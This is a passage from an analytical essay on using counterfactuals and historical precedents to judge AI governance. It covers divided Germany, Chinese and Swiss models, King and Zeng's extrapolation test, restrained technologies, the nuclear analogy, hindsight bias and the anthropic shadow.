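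Secrecy and poor design probably made Soviet reactors more dangerous, but the evidence does not show how safe the reactors would have been in a planned economy that was open about its mistakes.

### Divided Germany

Divided Germany comes closest to changing the economic system while holding the country constant. After 1945 Germans with the same language, laws and industrial traditions lived under planning in the east and markets in the west, mainly because of an agreement among the armies that had defeated them. Neither side had chosen its system to suit the local technology.

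East German officials made microelectronics a national priority in the late 1970s and went on to spend billions of marks on it, whereas Barnett's argument implies that they would have neglected computing. In 1988 Carl Zeiss Jena, the state-owned optics company, presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a one-megabit memory chip. Japanese companies were already mass-producing such chips, which East Germany never managed to do. It did make an older type of chip, but each one cost roughly a hundred times as much in East German marks as the world price in West German ones. Even allowing for the weaker currency, this was a very poor return on the spending. The planners had a motive to amass computing power but could not do so efficiently.

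The war split Zeiss in two, but the halves started from such different positions that comparing them is a flawed test of central planning. The western half, in Oberkochen, now makes the optics for ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines. The eastern half, in Jena, lost about eighty of the company's leading scientists and managers when American troops took them west in 1945, and the Soviet authorities later removed most of its machinery as reparations. Anyone who simply compared the two halves would attribute the effects of both losses to planning.

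East and West Germany differed in more than their economic systems. West Germany received American aid, while East Germany paid reparations and faced Western export controls. Roughly three million people also left the east before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, many of them young and skilled. Their departure was partly an effect of East Germany's system, so an analyst can't simply subtract it when comparing the two economies.

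The contrast between East and West Germany is much less dramatic on safety. In December 1975 a short circuit at the East German nuclear plant at Greifswald started a fire that disabled most of one reactor's cooling pumps. The public learned of it only after the Wall fell, some fourteen years later. In December 1987 operators at Biblis, in West Germany, ran a reactor for hours before noticing that a valve was open, and the public learned of that a year later from an American trade journal. Both countries kept these incidents from their citizens, but East Germany did so for much longer. After reunification the German authorities closed the Greifswald reactors, which did not meet western standards. Greifswald used Soviet designs, so its record reflects membership of the Soviet bloc as well as planning.

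### China and publicly funded models

China is a poor test of economic planning, although it is the obvious place to look for an alternative to American capitalism among today's leading AI countries. Sanders and Schneier describe it as a different political and economic system and credit it with success in developing open-weight models, which anyone can download. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI raised money from private investors, and Alibaba lists its shares in New York. These companies compete fiercely in a market that the state steers and partly finances.

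The gap in capability is now small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models at the start of December 2026. Those three months don't measure the effect of China's economic system. American chip export controls and the American head start have presumably widened the gap, while China's ability to learn from published American research and from American models has presumably narrowed it. The export controls could even be hiding that the Chinese system is faster than the American one.

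The controls are also changing. Since November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres, including those outside China, that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power completely. If that happens, the slowdown will be evidence about the effect of chip access, but someone who looks only at release dates could easily mistake it for evidence about state direction.

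Safety practice doesn't divide neatly by country either. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D−. But the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D, while Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+. The spread among American companies was almost as wide as that across the whole index. Chinese companies publish less about their internal practices, so graders who rely on public evidence may underrate them. China's rules for public chatbots are strict, but they largely concern political content, so obeying them is weak evidence that a company manages catastrophic risk.

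Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, offers a different comparison because universities and a national supercomputing centre built it in a market economy without a profit motive. Sanders and Schneier call it the best example of AI development in the democratic public interest, because its developers used properly licensed data, an existing public computer and renewable hydropower. These benefits are real, but they have little to do with whether an advanced model might escape its developers' control.

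Apertus is far behind the best commercial models, and its small budget explains much of the gap. Its developers trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one-eightieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Public researchers with xAI's budget might have done much better. But if Barnett is right that public bodies have weaker reasons to buy computing power, the small budget is itself an effect of public ownership. Switzerland is also a small country, though, and a wealthy government that feared falling behind might spend far more.

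In the Chicago race model, a public project that put safety first could encourage private competitors to be more careful. UChicago News describes Switzerland as advancing a similar approach. Apertus, the Swiss public model, is not yet a test of this idea, because a company has no reason to change its plans for a competitor so far behind.

### A planned economy with modern computing

All the evidence so far comes from planned economies with little computing power or market economies with a lot of it. Critics of capitalism ask about a planned economy with a lot of computing power, which has never existed. This combination breaks the minimal-rewrite rule and may also be too far from the data for anyone to judge.

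The political scientists King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, devised a way to test for this. They point out that someone with American data could reasonably estimate how much a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same formula would also produce an answer for a rise of 200 points, but that answer would depend almost entirely on the analyst's choice of formula. Two formulas can fit the known data equally well and disagree enormously elsewhere. King and Zeng proved that for two such formulas,

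largest possible disagreement ≈ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the data

where L₁ and L₂ are limits on how steeply each formula can rise or fall. Trying more formulas doesn't help, because there are no data at that distance to choose between them.

*When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007) distinguishes interpolation, or estimating between known cases, from extrapolation, or estimating beyond them. If we know how much foreign aid countries received after one natural disaster and after three, we can make a sensible guess about two. A guess about four is much riskier, because the trend might change after three. King and Zeng applied their tests to an influential study of United Nations peacebuilding and found that its central causal conclusion required extrapolating too far from its data to be reliable, whatever method a researcher used.

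To see what happens when the economic system is one of the variables, suppose we could score the safety of a country's technology from 0 to 100.

| | Little computing power | A lot of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Market economy | 60 | 40 |
| Planned economy | 50 | Unknown |

If planning lowers the score by 10 points whatever the technology, the missing score is 30. If powerful computing is dangerous only because companies race to use it, a planned economy would stay at 50. If secrecy does three times as much damage when the technology is more powerful, planning's disadvantage would widen from 10 points to 30, leaving a score of 10. All three theories fit the three known scores, but a planned economy with modern computing would be safer than today's market economies under the second theory and much more dangerous under the third.

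King and Zeng measure distance by taking the difference on each variable, dividing it by that variable's range, and averaging the results. If planning and computing power both run from 0 to 1, the missing case, a fully planned economy with a lot of computing power, is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 from a planned economy with little computing power, and the same distance from a market economy with a lot. If we generously counted China as half planned, it would be only 0.25 away. Drawing conclusions about the missing case would still be extrapolation, because every country with a lot of computing power has less planning.

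Critics of the test proposed other measures of distance, which rely on assumptions about how the data arise. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng replied that observational data can't confirm these assumptions, but granted that their own test may be too conservative if the assumptions are correct. A theory can therefore support conclusions that the data alone can't, provided there is independent reason to believe it.

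Planned economies were slow to adopt new technology in industries as different as steel and computing, at many dates and in many countries. The usual explanation is that managers gained little from change. That explanation doesn't depend on how powerful the computers are, so a planned economy would probably have developed civilian AI more slowly than a market economy. It might not have been slower if its government came to see AI as a weapon, as the Soviet Union saw rockets.

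No theory of safety has comparable support. The race models imply that removing rivals would help, but planning within one country doesn't remove rivals abroad, and the Soviet record gives good reason to worry about hidden mistakes. The claims that a planned economy would have made AI safer or more dangerous are each at best "possible". The data bear much more directly on the narrower question of whether a publicly owned laboratory in a market economy would take fewer risks than a private one. Researchers could begin to answer it by giving public and private laboratories similar budgets and comparing what each does when a safety test goes badly.

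## Using the history of other technologies

Nobody has yet run that comparison between AI laboratories, but people have held back other technologies, sometimes for decades. These cases can supply examples of a valuable technology that somebody could have developed and didn't, which AI's own history lacks.

To use a case from another technology's history, an analyst has to show that a rule or norm made a difference to that technology and would make a difference to AI. The two technologies can differ in most respects, but they have to share whatever the rule needed in order to work, which Cartwright calls its support factors. For example, a government can stop an unlicensed nuclear power station because it takes years to build and nobody can hide it. Whether this lesson applies to AI depends heavily on whether inspectors can recognise a large training run as easily as a reactor, and not on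 what reactors and AI models produce.

### Three restrained technologies

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger. They cover geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and human challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine faster).

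| Technology | Who held it back | Estimated cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and activist groups, who opposed even small experiments | Benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, for an outlay of $1–10 billion a year |
| Nuclear power | Some governments, through bans or expensive safety rules | Up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | Ethics boards and medical norms | Billions or trillions of dollars and many thousands of lives |

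These estimates are very rough. A summary table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the cost of restraining nuclear power at $1–10 billion a year, and the lives lost for lack of covid challenge trials at between 100,000 and a million. The estimates also depend on what would have happened if the technologies had been pursued, which nobody observed. For example, the figure for geoengineering assumes that it would work without serious side effects, but the experiments that would have tested this were never run.

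AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is who could have captured the value. A cooler planet would benefit almost everyone, but no company could charge everyone for it. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by finishing their vaccines two months sooner, because demand was not changing that quickly. AI Impacts therefore can't say whether the financial incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. If it was closer to $10 billion, we can learn little about AI from these cases, because AI developers can charge their customers directly.

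Nuclear power is the most useful of the three for AI policy, because governments restrained it by law and countries made different choices. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors. The United States continued to allow new plants, but AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight raised the cost of building them tenfold. France had different rules and came to rely on reactors for a far larger share of its electricity.

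The contrast with France suggests that regulation mattered, but it can't show that regulation caused the whole tenfold increase. France's state-owned electricity company ordered dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, while American utilities ordered many different ones. American demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973 than the utilities had expected, which gave them another reason to cancel plants.

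Rules can also raise costs indirectly, by preventing builders from gaining experience. AI Impacts describes how reactors became cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, until about 1970. If that fraction is *r*, then after *n* doublings

cost = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If *r* were 20%, an invented figure, three doublings would cut the cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of its starting value. If rules prevented those doublings, the next reactor would cost about twice as much as it otherwise would, even if complying with the rules cost nothing. Limits on AI products might slow AI development in a similar way, since companies learn from their customers and use the revenue to pay for research. But companies might make their models much more capable while using them only internally. AI Impacts is very uncertain how far limits on deployment would hold back dangerous AI.

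The incentives of regulators may transfer to AI more easily. Officials get blamed for approving something harmful, but rarely for blocking something useful. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain how ethics boards and nuclear regulators could hold back work with such large potential gains. An AI regulator with the power to refuse permission would probably face the same incentives, but one that could only collect reports couldn't block anything.

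### Technologies that nobody built

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks technological restraint is more common than people assume. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists about twenty possible cases. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

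Maas argues that people overlook abandoned technologies because weapons that were built are remembered far more than those that weren't. When people do come across an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if it could have.

Maas's list covers very different kinds of restraint, however. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also includes OGAS, a Soviet computer network that failed because of infighting between ministries. Neither case is much evidence of whether people can give up a technology because it is dangerous. By Maas's own account, only a few cases seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public opinion.

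He also accepts that some of the conditions that helped people abandon past technologies are weaker for AI. Abandoning a technology was easier when it required years of work without a profitable product, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each new model, and no single institution could cancel the field.

### Selection on the outcome

AI Impacts and Maas collected cases of technologies that people had restrained, then asked what caused the restraint. Choosing cases by their result is called selection on the outcome, and it can make a cause look much more powerful than it is. Suppose we had complete records for 100 technologies, with these invented numbers.

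| | Restrained | Not restrained | Total | Share restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists opposed it | 8 | 36 | 44 | 18% |
| Scientists did not oppose it | 2 | 54 | 56 | 4% |

Scientists opposed 44 of the technologies, and 36 of those went ahead anyway. Opposition might still matter, because restraint was about five times as common with it as without it. Calculating the rate of restraint in either group requires data on the 90 technologies that went ahead as well as the ten that were restrained. Scientists had opposed eight of those ten, so someone who studied only the restrained technologies might conclude that scientific opposition usually works.

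Missing records can distort the comparison too. Scientists who campaign against a technology leave letters and newspaper articles, whereas a company that quietly drops an idea may leave nothing. Suppose historians had overlooked ten technologies that people abandoned without scientific opposition. Adding them would raise the second row to 12 restrained out of 66, which is also 18%, and the apparent effect of opposition would disappear.

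Even complete records would not show that opposition caused the restraint. Scientists might mostly oppose technologies that companies find it hard to profit from anyway. The same 100 technologies could divide like this:

| | Restrained when opposed | Restrained when unopposed |
|---|---|---|
| Value hard to capture | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Value easy to capture | 0 of 4 | 0 of 46 |

Opposition now makes no difference in either row. This is why AI Impacts' doubt about who could have captured geoengineering's value is serious. If lack of profit stopped geoengineering, a campaign by scientists may do little to stop a technology that earns billions.

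Political scientists have had the same argument about revolutions. Theda Skocpol linked the revolutions in France, Russia and China to foreign threats, and Barbara Geddes objected that many threatened countries had no revolution. In the Latin American cases Geddes collected, only one of eight serious military defeats was followed by a revolution within 20 years, and two revolutions happened without a recent defeat. She concluded that the evidence went against Skocpol.

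In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon agreed with Geddes about Skocpol's choice of cases but not about what the new data showed. About one in eight defeats was followed by a revolution. To estimate the rate without a defeat, Sekhon divided the history of the remaining countries into 20-year periods and found a revolution in about one in 18 of them. Defeat could therefore have made revolution more likely without guaranteeing it. The higher rate depends entirely on Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, so counting only revolutions within 15 years of a defeat, instead of 20, would have reduced it to zero. Sekhon also warned that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, in which case even a reliable difference in rates would not show what would have happened without the threat.

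### The nuclear analogy

Many AI governance researchers study one precedent closely, often nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. These works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. They usually acknowledge a difference between nuclear technology and AI when they draw a lesson.

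| Nuclear precedent | Lesson for AI | Acknowledged difference |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project | Don't postpone safety work in the hope of a long secret lead | Private companies lead AI development |
| The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control | Rivals won't accept a plan that locks in one country's advantage | No event has united opinion on AI as Hiroshima did on the bomb |
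| Governments control uranium and plutonium | Control advanced chips | Chips aren't radioactive, and people can copy a trained model |
| The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites | Create a similar agency for AI | Software changes quickly and is hard to monitor |

A difference between an earlier technology and AI can strengthen the lesson. If a wartime military laboratory could not keep its secrets, companies with thousands of civilian employees will probably find it harder. But the ease of copying a trained model seriously weakens the comparison between chips and uranium, because a thief who steals the model doesn't need the chips that trained it.

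Hatz argues that critics who list such differences miss much of the analogy's value. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, points to approaches that won't work, and makes ambitious proposals respectable, since governments once seriously discussed giving up control of atomic energy. She says none of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar.

This is convincing for concepts and ambitious proposals, which don't predict what a policy will do, but less so for warnings. "The Baruch Plan failed, so a similar plan for AI would fail" is as much a causal claim as "nuclear inspections worked, so AI inspections would work". Both assume that the conditions that decided the earlier outcome will be present again. The Baruch Plan might have failed because it favoured the United States, but Hatz also reports growing Cold War hostility, excessive secrecy and domestic politics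 as possible explanations. Whether the warning applies to AI depends on which of these mattered.

The review also selected works that draw lessons from nuclear history and make recommendations about AI, so it can show how researchers use the analogy but not how often they examined nuclear history and found nothing useful. Nuclear technology also has only one history, a limitation that some of the reviewed researchers acknowledge. By Fearon's formula, two cases and one suspected cause leave 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 degrees of freedom. A line can always be drawn through two points, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the line is right.

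### Cases chosen for policymakers

Governments have used historical comparisons as well. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise California on AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), draws its main lessons from the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, and in 1988 a student's program spread to 5–10% of connected machines within a day. Tobacco and energy companies had research on the harm their products did, but publicly stressed uncertainty. The report more briefly cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked.

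Bommasani and colleagues concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to find useful precedents, but it leaves out moments when regulation would have achieved nothing. Their six cases also all favor regulation, since weak oversight led to harm in three and regulation did good in the other three. None is a case where strict rules did more harm than good, which is how AI Impacts sees nuclear power. Someone who read only their California report would worry about regulating AI too late, while a reader of only AI Impacts might worry more about regulating it too strictly.

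The California report acknowledges that AI differs from its examples. People can protect themselves by wearing a seat belt or giving up smoking, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on society. A state can enforce a building code within its borders much more easily than it can control software. These differences weaken the report's lesson about hidden research less than its other lessons, because that lesson depends only on a company knowing more about a risk than the public does, which is true of AI companies. In a 2024 index cited in the report, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks.

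*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a different use of history. In June 2024 the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute brought together 12 people, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, to imagine a world in 2045 that had flourished with AI and explain how it came about. In the morning the participants mostly criticised the imagined worlds. Over lunch they heard three historical case studies, on machines that replaced workers, investment booms and monopolies. In the afternoon their discussion became broader.

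Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they did not formally test this. The participants had spent the morning getting used to the task, which might have broadened the discussion even without the history. The organisers had also sent them 30 pages of the case studies in advance, so the history could have influenced the morning session too. Lempert and colleagues suggest comparing workshops with and without case studies. That would be a much better test, but it would measure only whether history changes a discussion, not whether it makes conclusions more accurate. Some participants said that regulation had killed innovation in railways, while others blamed trade unions, and the workshop had no way to determine who was right.

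### Matching old failures to new ones

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a more measurable test of whether old governance failures help to classify new ones. The test comes from an earlier version of their system, and they don't present it as a main result. They sorted 57 cases by hand into seven types of failure, and 30 of the cases were historical, from fields such as finance, aviation and public health. One type is "governance lag", in which a danger grows faster than institutions respond. It includes both the World Health Organization's late declaration of an Ebola emergency and the rapid growth of computing power in AI.

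A language model's accuracy in classifying failures into seven types rose from 75% to 83% when it saw examples from outside AI. If the test had twelve cases, as a related check by Le and colleagues did, the model got one more answer right. The result suggests that some failures recur across technologies, but the improvement is small. The seven types also cover only part of what goes wrong with AI. When a classifier could answer "other", it placed only 7 of 26 reports from the AI Incident Database in any of them.

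The system did much worse at identifying which safeguard had failed. Le and colleagues used fixed rules to derive an answer for each of the same 26 incidents from its recorded details, and their own scheme agreed with that answer only 19% of the time. They explain that people often respond to an incident by addressing the damage, while the scheme is meant to identify the safeguard that would have prevented the incident. That counterfactual judgment is the part of the exercise that a policymaker most needs to get right.

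A comparison with official inquiries gave better results. Given neutral facts about 11 failures, a language model named the same broken safeguard as the inquiry in 8 of them. But the failures were well known, and included disasters such as Fukushima, so the model may have identified the events and repeated the findings from its training data.

None of this measures what causes governance to fail, because the 57 cases are there to illustrate failures. The collection has the same gap as a list of restrained technologies. It might contain many agreements that collapsed because nobody could check compliance, but to learn how much checking matters, we would also need agreements that lasted without it and agreements that collapsed despite it.

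### From "it worked then" to "it would work now"

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly agreed to slow development of the most advanced models. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which several works in Hatz's review discuss, is a tempting precedent for such an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 and had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991.

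The claim that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked is a counterfactual, because it implies that fewer missiles would have been removed without the treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and might have scrapped some missiles anyway. But the United States had only recently stationed its own missiles in Europe and would probably not have removed them without Soviet cuts, so the treaty probably did make a difference. Whether a similar agreement would work for AI depends on how far the conditions that helped the treaty also hold for AI.

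| Condition | Missile treaty | Agreement to slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to limit | Missiles and launchers | Could mean training runs, releases or internal use |
| A way to check | Inspectors at bases and factories | Inspectors could count chips but would struggle to tell what they are doing |
| Main rivals included | The two superpowers, but not China | Two companies, but not their other American and Chinese rivals |
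| Low cost of stopping | Missiles earned no revenue | New models attract customers and investors |
| Something to fall back on | Thousands of other nuclear weapons | Existing models, which the companies could keep selling |

Only the last condition clearly favours the AI agreement. The difficulty of checking compliance may be the easiest problem to fix. Hatz cites work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could check compliance if they concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in time. Le and colleagues analyse a hypothetical agreement between countries to restrain AI and conclude that it would break down without inspection, even if every country were willing to comply. Their conclusion rests on argument rather than observation, but it is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which rivals stop sooner if each can see immediately that the other has stopped.

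Inspections would not solve the problem of rivals outside the agreement, since the best public Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI may have a longer lead in models they haven't released, but a long slowdown by both would still let others catch up.

The missile treaty therefore offers little support for the claim that a promise between two companies would slow AI for long, so that claim is no better than "possible" on the scale of strength set out earlier. The treaty offers more support for a narrower claim, rated "more likely than not", that companies would keep to a limit on large training runs for longer if outsiders could inspect them.

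The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and complaining that China had never been bound by the limits. Le and colleagues attribute the collapse to restraint that the parties couldn't verify, but the complaint about China suggests that the treaty also had too few members. An AI agreement could fail for either reason. Better inspections might help if a company secretly breaks the limit, but if an outsider overtakes the companies that are complying, the agreement needs more members.

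## Errors of judgement about what might have been

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows that it happened. For example, leaving China out of the missile treaty looks like an obvious mistake now that we know the treaty collapsed in 2019, but it may have looked much less obvious in 1987. The bias can distort most of the judgements behind a counterfactual, including which alternative pasts seem realistic and which evidence seems important.

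### Knowing how it ended

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) measured hindsight bias with short accounts of little-known events. One described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students in Israel read an account of about 150 words and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of these groups received false information.

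| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to about 171% because each figure comes from a different group. Students thought the same account had pointed towards whichever ending they heard. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The reported ending seemed more likely in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

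Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable, since a Gurkha victory would be some evidence that the Gurkhas had been strong. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who didn't know the ending, they overshot by 8.7 points. The students could not recover the view they would have had without knowing the ending, and apparently didn't notice.

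People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards, when people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

The size of the effect is less certain than these results suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, but the other two, in 2024 and 2025, failed. Levy, writing before all three attempts, considered the wider evidence for hindsight bias substantial. It seems safer to expect the bias in historians' estimates than to subtract 10.8 points from each one.

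Someone who knows that ChatGPT succeeded can easily pick out the signs that pointed to it, such as the transformer in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020. Google's managers knew about both and had their own conversational model in 2021, yet they kept it in limited trials. Either they missed obvious signs, or the signs weren't obvious at the time. A critic who assumes the signs were obvious will judge both Google's managers and the regulators of 2021 too harshly.

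Fischhoff suggests that people may reason backwards from the outcome, which hides the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze backwards hides the wrong turns. Harvey's study of the Iraq War has this weakness. Fischhoff also points out that, over the longer term, people who underestimate how surprising the past was put their theories through very weak tests and find little reason to change them.

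### Imagining too many endings

Imagining how events could have gone differently is a natural remedy for overly deterministic thinking. According to Levy, people who do this give more weight to chance. But Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001) that it can lead people to give chance too much weight.

Tetlock and Lebow asked specialists how likely a peaceful ending had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and how likely a more violent one had been. These two probabilities should add up to 100%, and they came close. Tetlock and Lebow then had specialists divide the violent endings into six kinds. Fighting might stay in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and in either case it might kill fewer than 100 people, kill more with conventional weapons, or kill more with nuclear weapons. The probabilities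 of the six kinds added up to much more than specialists gave to violence as a whole, so the total, including peace, rose well above 100%.

Specialists made the same error about the rise of the West, which took centuries instead of days. The alternatives were that another civilisation, such as China, became dominant, or that none did. Specialists who were comfortable with ambiguity were more prone to the error than those who liked firm answers.

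Suppose an expert gives peace a 70% chance and violence 30%. Asked separately about six kinds of violence, the expert imagines each one, finds it believable, and answers 15%, 10%, 10%, 8%, 7% and 5%. These add up to 55%, which brings the total with peace to 125%. Dividing every figure by 1.25 brings the total back to 100% and lowers the chance of peace to 56%. But the division can't show whether the expert underrated violence at first or overrated it after picturing it in detail.

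This mistake is easy to make with the quiet AGI timeline. Whether its conclusion was more likely than not depended on *q*, the chance that AI would have been less safe by some route other than the one in the story. An analyst who lists eight separate routes and gives each a 10% chance gets a *q* of 80% without finding any new evidence.

### Whose counterfactuals seem plausible

Tetlock and Lebow also found that experts' theories influenced which counterfactuals they accepted. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was very reliable tended to dismiss the idea that the missile crisis had nearly ended in war. A near miss is hard to reconcile with the belief that deterrence, rather than luck, keeps such crises from ending in war.

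Political views had a similar effect in work Tetlock published in 1999. Conservative specialists on the Soviet Union were more likely than liberal ones to reject the idea that communism there would have become milder if Stalin had not won power. When Tetlock described imaginary discoveries in the Soviet archives, specialists found more fault with the research if they disliked its conclusions.

Someone who has good evidence for a theory should require stronger evidence for a claim that contradicts it. But it is a mistake to use the theory to decide what would have happened, then count the answer as further evidence for the theory. People on every side of the argument about AI can make this mistake.

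| | Easy to accept | Easy to dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of markets | Without competition, AI companies would have kept their pledges to pause | State laboratories would have raced just as hard |
| Defender of markets | A planned economy would have neglected AI | A government would have bought the same chips for military reasons |
| Critic of regulation | Without the AI Act, Siemens would have invested more in Europe | Europe would have been just as far behind anyway |
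| Defender of regulation | Under SB 1047, companies would have tested their models more carefully | They would have run the same tests without it |

None of these eight claims is absurd, but none has decisive evidence behind it. Someone who finds one claim in a row obvious and the other ridiculous is probably relying on a general view of companies or governments.

Levy describes a test for double standards, which is to ask whether one would react the same way if the identities were changed. A critic of markets might discount Busch's explanation of Siemens's investment plans because Siemens would gain from lighter rules. The same critic should then discount a regulator's account of the accidents its rules prevented, because the regulator would gain from a larger budget.

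Experts also use counterfactuals to protect failed predictions. Tetlock found that those whose forecasts had gone wrong often said they had almost been right, or had only misjudged the timing. Someone who predicted that SB 53 would slow AI releases could say it would have done so under a stricter regulator, and someone who expected competition to cause a disaster by 2026 could say it very nearly did. Either might be correct. But if people accept near misses only when doing so helps their own side, no outcome can count against them.

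### Survival as evidence

When a dangerous situation ends safely, some people conclude that the danger was small and others that everyone was lucky. Suppose a country has come through five similar crises without disaster. If each crisis had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all five was 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each had a 50% chance, it was 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The record is therefore about 19 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should now assign the lower one a probability of about 95%.

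Even at the lower risk of 10% per crisis, the chance of at least one disaster in the next five crises is 41%. This assumes that the risk is the same each time, which is doubtful for AI because each generation of models is more capable than the last. Surviving the release of five weaker models may be weak evidence about the risk from a sixth, stronger one.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes a more fundamental objection to learning from survival. ("Anthropic" here refers to the existence of observers, not to the AI company.) However dangerous the world is, nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone, so people who judge the danger from their own past may underestimate it.

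If this is right, the five crises are weaker evidence than they seem. Let *P* be the chance that a crisis ends in disaster and *Q* the chance that anyone would be left afterwards to study it. Among the histories that leave someone to study them, the chance that a given crisis ended safely is

(1 − *P*)/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Raising this to the fifth power for each level of risk, and dividing one result by the other, gives the strength of the evidence.

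| Chance that someone survives a disaster (*Q*) | Support for a 10% risk over a 50% risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 19 to 1 |
| 50% | 5.8 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0% | 1 to 1 |

In the bottom row, survivors learn nothing. Ćirković and colleagues also conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates from the historical record for events that would certainly destroy humanity. Their paper is mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, so applying it to political crises extends their argument. Even on their view, the effect would be small for most such crises. A nuclear war over Cuba would have been horrific, but some people would probably have survived to study it.

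Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the anthropic shadow doesn't exist. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived any eruption on Earth. Both know that no eruption has wiped out life on Earth. Jill can treat this as evidence that such eruptions are rare, since she could have found a dead planet. In Thomas's view, Jack should draw the same conclusion because he has practically the same evidence. It makes no difference that Jack could not have lived to see other evidence, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they actually have.

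Thomas also disputes the best-known number in the original paper. Ćirković and colleagues suppose that each million-year period has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Survivors would then find eruptions in only about one period in 11, so the true rate would be 5.5 times what the record suggests. Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that someone who finds one eruption in 11 periods should multiply by 5.5, because eruptions at a 50% rate would probably have killed everyone long ago.

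We can check this by comparing a true rate of 50% with a true rate of one in 11, given a record of 11 periods with one eruption that humans survived.

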